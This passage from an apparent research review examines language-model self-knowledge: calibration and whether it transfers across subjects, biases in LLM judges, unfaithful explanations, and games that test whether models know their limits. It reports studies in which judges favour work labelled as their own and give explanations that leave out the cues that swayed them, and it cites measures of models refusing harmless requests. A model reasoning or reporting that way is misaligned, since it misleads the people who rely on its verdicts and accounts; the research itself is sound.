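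A model's reports can match its choices because both have the same cause, even if the decision process doesn't cause the reports. Similarly, a barometer is useful for predicting storms because falling air pressure both moves its needle and brings a storm, but the storm doesn't move the needle. A stored preference could influence both the model's choices and its reports without the model observing itself choose. If something later in the process, such as a bias towards option A, distorted the choices, the reports might not show it.

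The findings also can't establish second-order representation, in which the model represents the preference as a fact about its own decision-making. As with Macbeth, the stored belief may be about the character rather than the model, and a belief about Prometheus that served both tasks would produce the same pattern of shared weights. The comparison does make it less likely that the model learned its choices and its reports separately.

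The task is also narrow. Every preference was a fixed set of five weights that belonged to a fictitious character and that the researchers had put into the model. The example judge's preference for long answers would have come from ordinary training and would not belong to a named character. It might also be spread through the whole model, so researchers would have no small adapter to switch off.

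## Whether knowledge of one's own accuracy carries over to new subjects

A self-report can have the right cause and still be accurate in only a narrow range of cases. Suppose someone trains the example judge to predict its own errors on pairs of history essays, using thousands of verdicts that an expert has checked. The judge may learn only which kinds of history essay it gets wrong, which won't help it with computer code. Or it may learn to recognise some sign in its own processing that a verdict is doubtful, which could help with any subject. Testing it on code would show which it had learned.

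Transfer is therefore a good test of how general a model's self-knowledge is. A system that understands the limits of its judgement should recognise them even in subjects where nobody has trained it to. A model can't know without an answer key that it gets 60% of questions about eye diseases right, so it would be unfair to expect that. But it might still be able to tell which of its answers are more doubtful than the rest.

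### Overconfidence and discrimination

A model is overconfident on average if its confidence is higher than its accuracy. Discrimination is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Either can be good while the other is bad, as Cacioli (2026) shows in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* with two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 95% |
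| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 88% |
| Average overconfidence | none | 8 points |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.5 | 1 |

AUROC is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5. Model A's confidence never varies, so it can't help anyone find its errors. A user of Model B can discard every answer with confidence below 80% and keep only right ones.

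Average overconfidence is also much easier to correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models further trained on human feedback seemed very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. No such adjustment would help Model A, because its right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence.

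### From trivia to arithmetic

Kadavath and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, also ran an early test of transfer. They had a model with 52 billion parameters answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times. If it was right 20 times, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The model learned to output the probability that it knew the answer from the question alone, before answering. The researchers then tested it on other tasks, and compared it with a model that had practised on most of them:

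| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on all tasks except word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Some of the models' ability to tell which questions they would get right carried over to every new task, but outside arithmetic it was much weaker than what direct training achieved. In arithmetic, the model trained on trivia alone could rank the sums quite well by how likely it was to get them right, but its probabilities were a long way off. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.194, against 0.042 when the training included arithmetic. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% gives 0.25. On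 new tasks the models were mostly underconfident.

The model's confidence also rose when it was given relevant information. It estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, its estimate rose to 78%. A memorised list of easy topics can't easily explain this change, but an outsider who saw the article would also have become more confident that the model could answer.

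The researchers worried that the model had only learned how hard questions are in general. To check, they trained two smaller models that had already learned from different text, and compared their confidence on 1,476 trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's average confidence was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions only it could answer than on those only the other could. This gap is a sign of self-knowledge, and its small size fits the later finding that question difficulty is largely the same across models.

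### What carries over

Kadavath and colleagues established that something carries over to new subjects, but did not identify what. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small, openly available models to predict their own accuracy, then worked out what the predictions tracked. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, so success depended mostly on what they already knew.

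The researchers added adapters and a probe to each model and trained them to predict, before the model answered a question, the probability it would give to the correct option. This probability was their measure of the model's accuracy on that question. They left whole topics out of the training. In medicine, for example, they trained the models on 18 subjects, including surgery and pharmacology, and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

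Before training, the researchers asked the models for a percentage, and the replies had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that were all outside the training. Part of the improvement may be due to the switch from a stated percentage to a probe. No one can separate that effect from the effect of training, because an untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers. But a correlation of 0.73 still looks like very successful transfer.

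The success has a systematic flaw, which involves a quantity called output consistency. This measures how concentrated a model's answers are on a single option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i. H is the entropy, which increases as the model spreads its probability more evenly. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct.

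Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.94 to one wrong option and 0.02 to each of the other three, including the correct one. With natural logarithms, H = 0.058 + 3 × 0.078 ≈ 0.293, and log 4 ≈ 1.386. The model's consistency is 1 − 0.293/1.386 ≈ 0.79, but its accuracy is only 0.02. Here is how that compares with some other cases:

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other options | Accuracy | Consistency |
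|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that confuses consistency with accuracy will be about right in the first and third cases and hopelessly wrong in the second. This is roughly what happened in medicine. Qwen3.5-9B had high confidence on questions that it nearly always got right, lower confidence on those in between, and high confidence again on many that it nearly always got *wrong*. In arithmetic it didn't make this mistake:

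| Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

When a competent model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is usually right, so consistency and accuracy often go together. This is why, in medicine, a model's confidence can follow its consistency and still have a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy.

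Yax and colleagues think the difference between the two subjects comes from how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training included both easy addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology and surgery are much less alike than these kinds of arithmetic. To test this, they tried every trained model on every set of questions. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in medicine and the academic subjects. Models trained on medicine or the academic subjects followed consistency everywhere.

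The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the predictions resembled consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

### Consistency first, accuracy later

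Early in training, the models' confidence followed consistency more than accuracy. On medicine and the academic subjects, this was true whether or not the questions were in the training data. As training continued, confidence came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never on topics outside them. In arithmetic, the first stage was very brief, and confidence soon followed accuracy more than consistency on both the training and the test questions.

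To observe the later stage in medicine, the researchers trained the model on the same questions eight times. By then, it could have memorised which of those questions it gets wrong, which is closer to recalling past results than to understanding its limits. Yax and colleagues compare this to contamination, where test answers leak into the training data.

The probe might have picked up consistency only because it read the end of the network, where the model is about to turn its activations into option probabilities. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but in medicine and the academic subjects, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before. The special ability to follow accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared. Consistency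 therefore seems to be available well before the model reaches its answer, whereas predicting accuracy in familiar subjects may depend on something in the later layers.

Calling this *self*-prediction is odd, because the adapters left the trained models unable to answer questions, so each one was predicting the accuracy of its earlier, unaltered version.

### Other attempts at transfer

Confidence training in one subject can also help in another, but not always in both directions. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine several facts, improved confidence on medical cases, but training on the medical cases did not improve confidence on HotpotQA. The paper suggests that this is because the reasoning differs in complexity. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that its confidence training on mathematics led to better calibration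 on trivia and advanced science questions than rival training methods did, though this doesn't establish that the resulting confidence was good enough to rely on.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) poses a more serious challenge to the idea that only consistency carries over. The researchers trained a small added component to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer was right. On six datasets outside the training, the component beat the probability of the answer's tokens by 0.09 in AUROC, slightly more than the 0.08 on familiar datasets. So the hidden state contained useful information that those probabilities didn't, and this information carried over. But the probability of one answer isn't the same as the spread across all the options, so the result doesn't directly contradict Yax and colleagues.

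In the same study, a fixed confidence threshold was less reliable on new datasets. Of the answers above it, 95% were right on familiar datasets and 88% on the new ones. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because the underlying model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%.

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) proposes that confidence carries over to new subjects because the relationship between a model's probabilities and its correctness is much the same across subjects. If so, a model's confidence could be useful in a new subject even if the model knew nothing about it. The paper calls this a hypothesis and acknowledges having no direct evidence that models have an "intrinsic sense" of whether a token is correct.

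### Where confidence is least informative

Models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in some subjects than in others. If a single grasp of its own limits served a model in every subject, we might expect it to do this about equally well in all of them. Cacioli's *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100.

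| Kind of question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The models' accuracy was lowest on the applied questions, at 83%, so easy questions don't explain the ranking. The differences in the middle of the table are too small to trust. The profiles of individual models are also unreliable. When Cacioli randomly split each model's questions in half, the profiles from the two halves had a typical correlation of only 0.16. The atlas is therefore a reason to be careful with science and formal reasoning in general, but it isn't reliable enough to show where a particular model is weak.

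Cacioli suggests that applied questions in law or medicine often depend on specific stored facts, which gives a model a clearer sign of whether it knows the answer. In formal reasoning, a series of plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer. This would fit the earlier finding that a model's activations contain some private information about its success on factual questions but none about its success on mathematics questions.

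But stored facts can't be the whole explanation. Cacioli's other study, the source of Models A and B, used trivia questions, which require little reasoning, and science and technology still came out worst for all four models tested. It measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, over 224,000 answers in all, and used the formula

information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

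H(correctness) is how uncertain we are whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1. The real models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia, so their confidence removed less than a third of the uncertainty. One of them, Gemma-2, scored 0.275 in popular culture and 0.079 in science and technology.

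Keeping only the half of Llama-3-Base's answers with the highest confidence would raise its accuracy from 48% to 74%. Doing the same for Gemma-2, which had the least informative confidence, would raise its accuracy from 63% to 80%. Gemma-2 would still be more accurate because it started with a higher accuracy, but it would gain less from selecting answers by confidence.

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean better self-knowledge. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC in the atlas rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence, but it was almost as confident as before about the ones it still got wrong. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, but here confidence on the remaining errors fell noticeably too, from an average of 89 to 81.

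How well a model appears to know its own accuracy also depends on how it is asked. In a separate test, models had to keep or withdraw each answer, and across 20 models the results had no relationship with their AUROC in the atlas. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers in that test, yet in the atlas its stated confidence was among the more informative.

Cacioli withdrew several claims from earlier versions of both studies. In the study of trivia questions, errors in the automatic marking had made the least accurate models seem to have the most informative confidence. The marking had rejected many correct answers because they were inside longer sentences, and had missed 53% of one model's correct answers.

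In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their performance on 38 tasks in several ways, such as how much effort a task took and how able they were to do it. Ratings of effort best predicted failure on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that needed recall. So even when a model has some information about its errors, asking "How confident are you?" may not be the best way to get it.

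On unusual tasks, a model's stated confidence can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which of several answers came from a teenager. Three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 reported close to 88% confidence for nearly every guess. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families were more confident in answers they had made up than in correct ones. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance, so a user would have done better to trust the answers with the lowest confidence.

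### Partial self-knowledge, or a substitute for it

Yax and colleagues regard tracking consistency as a "first-person" form of metacognition, because the model uses a fact about its own state. They call learning one's accuracy on familiar topics a "third-person" form, since an observer could learn it from the same results. They see consistency as the best estimate of correctness a model has when it can't check its beliefs against the truth. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and may not be able to tell them apart by examining its own state.

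A short calculation supports them. Suppose that a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that an option with probability pᵢ is correct with probability pᵢ. In that case, the model's accuracy on the question will also be pᵢ. The accuracy it should expect is therefore

Σ pᵢ × pᵢ = Σ pᵢ².

In the worked case above, this gives 0.94² + 3 × 0.02² ≈ 0.88. Like consistency, the sum depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are. With four options, its minimum is 0.25, when all four are equally probable. A sensible model using only these probabilities would therefore never predict that it would do worse than chance. Qwen3.5-9B never predicted this in medicine, although it did worse than chance on many questions.

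People may work in a similar way. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Consistency there meant the chance of giving the same answer again, a slightly different measure. If consistency counts as partial self-knowledge in people, it is hard to deny that it does in models.

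Yax and colleagues also argue that a finite system may be unable to represent all its own limits, much as a map can't contain a complete drawing of itself. This argument is weaker because a useful fact about one's limits can be very short, such as "I go wrong mostly when the longer answer is worse."

Consistency is arguably only a substitute for general self-knowledge, because it can reveal hesitation but misses exactly the errors that self-knowledge ought to reveal. If the example judge strongly prefers long answers, it will pick the longer answer every time in many of the pairs where that answer is worse, so its consistency will be high even though it is wrong. The stronger the bias, the more confident the judge will be in its biased verdicts.

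Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and then had them answer each question three more times. One model made nine errors, and for four of them, all three extra answers agreed with the mistake. The same was true of two of the other model's eight errors.

However, both models' stated confidence was much better than this agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.95 against 0.78. The models apparently had information about their errors that three repeated answers didn't capture. Seventeen errors are too few to support a strong conclusion, and three answers give only a crude measure of consistency, but the result counts against the idea that consistency is the only information a model has about its own accuracy.

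Consistency gives a model real case-level self-knowledge, because it is information about the model's own state that bears on whether a particular answer is right. It works in subjects where nobody has checked the model's answers. But it is a poor substitute for general self-knowledge, because it doesn't show where the model's firm beliefs tend to be false. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, the models learned this only from their results, and what they learned didn't carry over.

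A model could rely on its record in familiar subjects and on consistency elsewhere. Yax and colleagues speculate that this combination may come close to the best self-knowledge possible. Their models already did something like this, shifting their predictions from accuracy to consistency as the questions became less familiar. Nobody knows how the models make this switch. They need not represent where their experience ends, because an unfamiliar question may fail to bring up a stored result, leaving consistency as the only signal.

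## Whether judging models know their biases and act on their limits

Judging models are useful for studying general self-knowledge because researchers can measure a judge's bias directly and compare it with the judge's description of itself. Other experiments test whether models use what they know about their limits when wrong decisions are penalized.

### Three common biases

A judging model has position bias if it tends to prefer an answer because of where it appears, for example because it comes first. It has length bias, or verbosity bias, if it tends to prefer longer answers even when they are no better. It has self-preference if it tends to rate its own answers above equally good ones from other models.

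*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three possible biases in judging models: favouring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. Most of the judges in the study favoured the first answer. When the researchers padded answers with repetitive lists, GPT-4 favoured the padded versions much less often than the other judges did. The data were too limited to show whether the judges favoured their own answers.

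*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judging models it tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o also marked answers down for padding while rewarding more complete ones. A judge that relied only on what people write about AI judges could therefore get the direction of its own bias wrong.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers high marks may just write good answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose instead of write. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character. Each model made 30 selections, each time picking 20 ingredients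 as the most useful for a story. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told where they came from.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. When the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, average self-preference was only 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Self-preference still varied a good deal between judges, so some may favour their own selections.

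A judge may also have to see its own prose to favour it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers, and had trained people score the same answers. In simplified form, they assumed that

judge's score = β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own).

For example, if β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the human score is 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's equally good answer 0.40. The researchers found that γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

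### Telling a judge whose work it is

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, and half the time this was false. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, each matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost the same when it didn't know the source. (Each model had made only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair.) The judge then scored both selections in each pair twice, once with the label "your own selection" and once with the label "another language model". (They repeated each scoring three times.)

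| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the real source made practically no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them both raised the scores of work they believed was theirs and lowered the scores of work they believed wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

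The effect was smaller when the judges scored full research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also found that models' favouritism depended on which model they believed they were. Such a judge would therefore describe its bias more accurately as "I favour answers that I believe are mine" than as "I favour my own answers". On that description, it would show no bias when it has no idea whose answer it is reading.

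### Reasons that leave out the cause

A judge usually explains its verdict, and people may take the explanation as an account of its criteria. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that hidden cues often influenced models' answers but didn't appear in the chain of thought, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026). The models gave plausible reasons instead, much like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

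*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same problem in judges. The researchers labelled two answers, for instance as written in 2025 and 1950, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted towards the supposedly newer answer by 30% on factual questions and 16% on creative writing. The judges also preferred answers labelled as an expert's. They never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

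Tapwal and colleagues studied such explanations in more detail, using five small open models as judges. In most of their tests, one model wrote two versions of the same summary, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one version as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of summarising program. They compared the judges' verdicts with those they gave when shown no labels, swapped labels, or a meaningless but official-looking badge.

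The results for the judges' direct verdicts were hard to interpret. With the first set of labels, all the change in their verdicts was in the direction the labels favoured, but almost none was when the labels were swapped. A judge that believed the labels should have followed them both times. Perhaps seeing labels pushed these judges towards the same summary, whatever the labels said.

The measure also exaggerates small effects, because it gives the share of the change that follows the labels, not the size of the change. If a judge split 100 choices 50–50 between two summaries without labels and 51–49 towards the favoured one with them, it would get the maximum score of 1.

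When the researchers showed the swapped labels and then corrected them, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, a large share for summaries with the same content. But telling a model that it had the wrong information may also suggest that its verdict was wrong.

The clearest result concerns length. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text to see whether judges would reward the padding and justify this by praising the summary's "detail". They tried three ways of judging:

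| How the judge reached its verdict | Increase in verdicts for the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict and a brief reason | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Wrote notes with quotations, then scored using only those notes | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

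(The ranges cover the five judges.)

Asking the judges to work through sensible criteria made them more vulnerable to padding, perhaps because "completeness" let them justify preferring the longer text. Making them commit to their evidence before choosing worked much better, but those judges also called most of the equivalent pairs a tie, which makes bias harder to detect.

Some of the study's other figures are doubtful. It reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. By the study's formula, that would require a cosine similarity between −0.5 and −0.62, which is very unlikely for two short comments on the same summaries. The study also gives no confidence intervals, and small models may explain themselves worse than large ones. But together with *The Silent Judge*, it gives good reason not to accept a judge's explanation as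 a list of what influenced its verdict.

### Information the verdict doesn't use

A judge may have the information it needs to correct a biased verdict and still not use it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a probe on each judge's activations to predict which answer people preferred, and the probes were right 84.6% of the time.

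A probe could do well on this test by learning to choose the answer that looks worse. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, its accuracy fell to 68.6%. That is still well above the 50.7% they got after shuffling the correct answers, so the judges contained some information about which answer was better. On two other tasks, where a judge scored one answer at a time against written criteria, the probes had no advantage.

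This information is about the answers, so it isn't self-knowledge, and the probe had to be trained on human verdicts to use it. But the result suggests that some biased verdicts come from overweighting appearance rather than from failing to detect which answer is better. A judge that knew it had this general tendency could perhaps correct for it.

To check a judge's account of its criteria, researchers also need to know how much each criterion affects its verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimated the weights of 87 attributes in the verdicts of 19 judges. On average, a correct final answer counted in an answer's favour 4.3 times as much as a typical attribute, and harmfulness counted against it 5.7 times as much. These estimates are uncertain because many attributes occur together. A researcher could still ask each judge to state its own weights and compare them with the estimates, as Plunkett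 and colleagues did in their experiment with Macbeth's flats.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Judges' views also matter when researchers use judges to check other models' self-descriptions. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to rate how well statements described them. The statements covered typical AI behaviour, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each model rated each statement 30 times and gave very consistent answers.

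Contreras grouped the statements into five traits, then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests. Three leading models judged all the replies for the same traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The correlations below show how far the self-descriptions, the people and the judges agreed on which models had more of each trait:

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
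|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (stays within the request) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious and refuses) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and disclaimers) | .40 | .20 | .53 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were nearly useless. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but even there the 95% confidence interval included zero, and models that called themselves verbose wrote hardly more words than the others (.12).

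For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Someone who used only AI judges could therefore be misled into thinking that the models knew themselves reasonably well. One possible explanation is that models share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, which influences both their self-descriptions and their judgements of other models.

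There is some statistical support for this. If a single underlying trait explained all three sets of scores, with strengths a (self-descriptions), b (judges) and c (people), each between 0 and 1, the three correlations would be ab, bc and ac. Since ac = (ab)(bc)/b² and b² is at most 1, the correlation between self-descriptions and people would be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. It was .18, but with only 25 models, chance could easily produce this shortfall. The difference between .53 and .18 was significant in a single test (p = .042), but Contreras did not correct for looking at several traits, and calls the pattern suggestive.

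The study's test is also demanding, because the models' self-descriptions can only put them in the right order if each model knows how it compares with the others. A model might correctly believe that it often refuses requests without knowing that most other models refuse even more. This is less of a problem for a judge's biases, because a judge can say that it favours the first answer without knowing anything about other judges.

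### Asking a model to predict its own bias

The most direct test would ask a judging model to predict how much position, length or authorship will affect its verdicts, then compare its prediction with the measured effect. Literature searches for this section found no such test. The test should be fairly easy to run for position bias, because an experimenter can swap the order of the answers and count how many verdicts change, without knowing which answer is better.

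In the nearest experiment, reported in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran each case without either detail, which showed what each model would decide if it didn't know them. They then asked the models to estimate that decision while seeing the person's race and gender.

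The researchers measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A difference of 1.34 multiplies the odds of "yes" by nearly 4, and one of 3.85 by about 47.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B's average distance from its blind decision | GPT-4.1's average distance from its blind decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
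| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate what you would decide if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The models' decisions differed more from their blind decisions when they were asked to imagine not knowing than when they were given no instruction. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men, but when it tried to estimate its blind decision, it favoured women by a wider margin.

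The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups. Much of the added error came from a general shift towards "yes", so the models may have had some idea of their bias without being able to work out its effect on a particular decision. Even so, a judge that tried to correct its length bias by imagining it hadn't noticed the length might make its judgements worse overall.

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a better option, a tool for sending the case to a fresh copy of themselves without the details about race and gender. When asked to estimate what they would decide without those details, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. Both mostly accepted the copy's decision. A judge could learn about its position bias in the same way, by showing a copy the answers in the opposite order. It would be inferring the bias from evidence, but it would still learn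 something true about how it decides.

### Two games that reward self-knowledge

All these tests rely on models' statements, and models are trained on a great deal of text about how people and AI systems describe themselves. Animals can't describe themselves, so psychologists have tested their self-knowledge through their choices. Some experiments let an animal skip a test when it is unsure, and others require it to prepare for what it will need later. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces two games that test language models in a similar way.

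In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and must either answer it or pass it to a teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model first sees how the teammate did on similar questions. Suppose the model would get 50 out of 100 questions right, and the teammate gets 60% right whether or not the model could answer them. If the model passes every question to the teammate, the team should get 60 right. If the model knows exactly which questions it can answer, it should answer those 50 and pass on the rest. The teammate should get 30 of the other 50 right, for a total of 80.

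Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model got right without a teammate. He compared these results with the model's choices in the game, after accounting for things an outsider could see, such as the question's topic and length. Many models were more likely to answer questions they had got right before, but the effect was weak, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. A second measure, based on how unsure a model had been among the possible answers, reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

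The models often relied at least as much on how hard a question looked, and they used these cues badly. For example, several were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they were better than average at them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team outscored both the model and the teammate working alone. It did so on two of the four sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

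Ackerman mentions another possible explanation, which is that developers may have trained some models to know what kinds of questions they are good at. He treats this as a problem because it wouldn't involve introspection. It would still count as general self-knowledge, as long as the model had learned facts about itself and not just which questions are hard for everyone.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It learns that the answer was wrong, which may be untrue, and has to give a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it said before. As a comparison, Ackerman told the model that its answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. The score is

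(change rate in the game − change rate in the comparison) / (1 − change rate in the comparison).

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the comparison and 60% in the game, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The best models showed about half the change that perfect self-knowledge would produce.

A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices less predictable. Ackerman looked for signs of these strategies. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. But models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If they were imagining their earlier answer and avoiding it, a confident answer should have been the easiest to avoid. Perhaps the instruction mainly changed answers when the model had already been close to choosing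 another option.

### Accepting work and learning from failure

Ackerman's game has no penalty for passing a question to a teammate. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) penalised mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They first asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying any of them. Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, though most could predict to some extent which ones they would solve.

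The researchers then offered the models nine paid programming jobs in a row. A model earned $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. It could do half the jobs on average, so accepting every job would earn nothing, the same as declining every job. The model could see its earlier choices and results. The researchers repeated the game 512 times.

If p is the model's chance of success, accepting a job earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model that maximized its average earnings should accept whenever p is above 50%. A model that gave losing a dollar twice the weight of earning one should accept only when p > 2(1 − p), which means p above about 67%. If this second model's estimate of p for a typical job fell from 70% to 65%, it would switch from accepting such jobs to declining them. Some models changed in roughly this way, with a modest drop in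 confidence and a large drop in the number of jobs they accepted.

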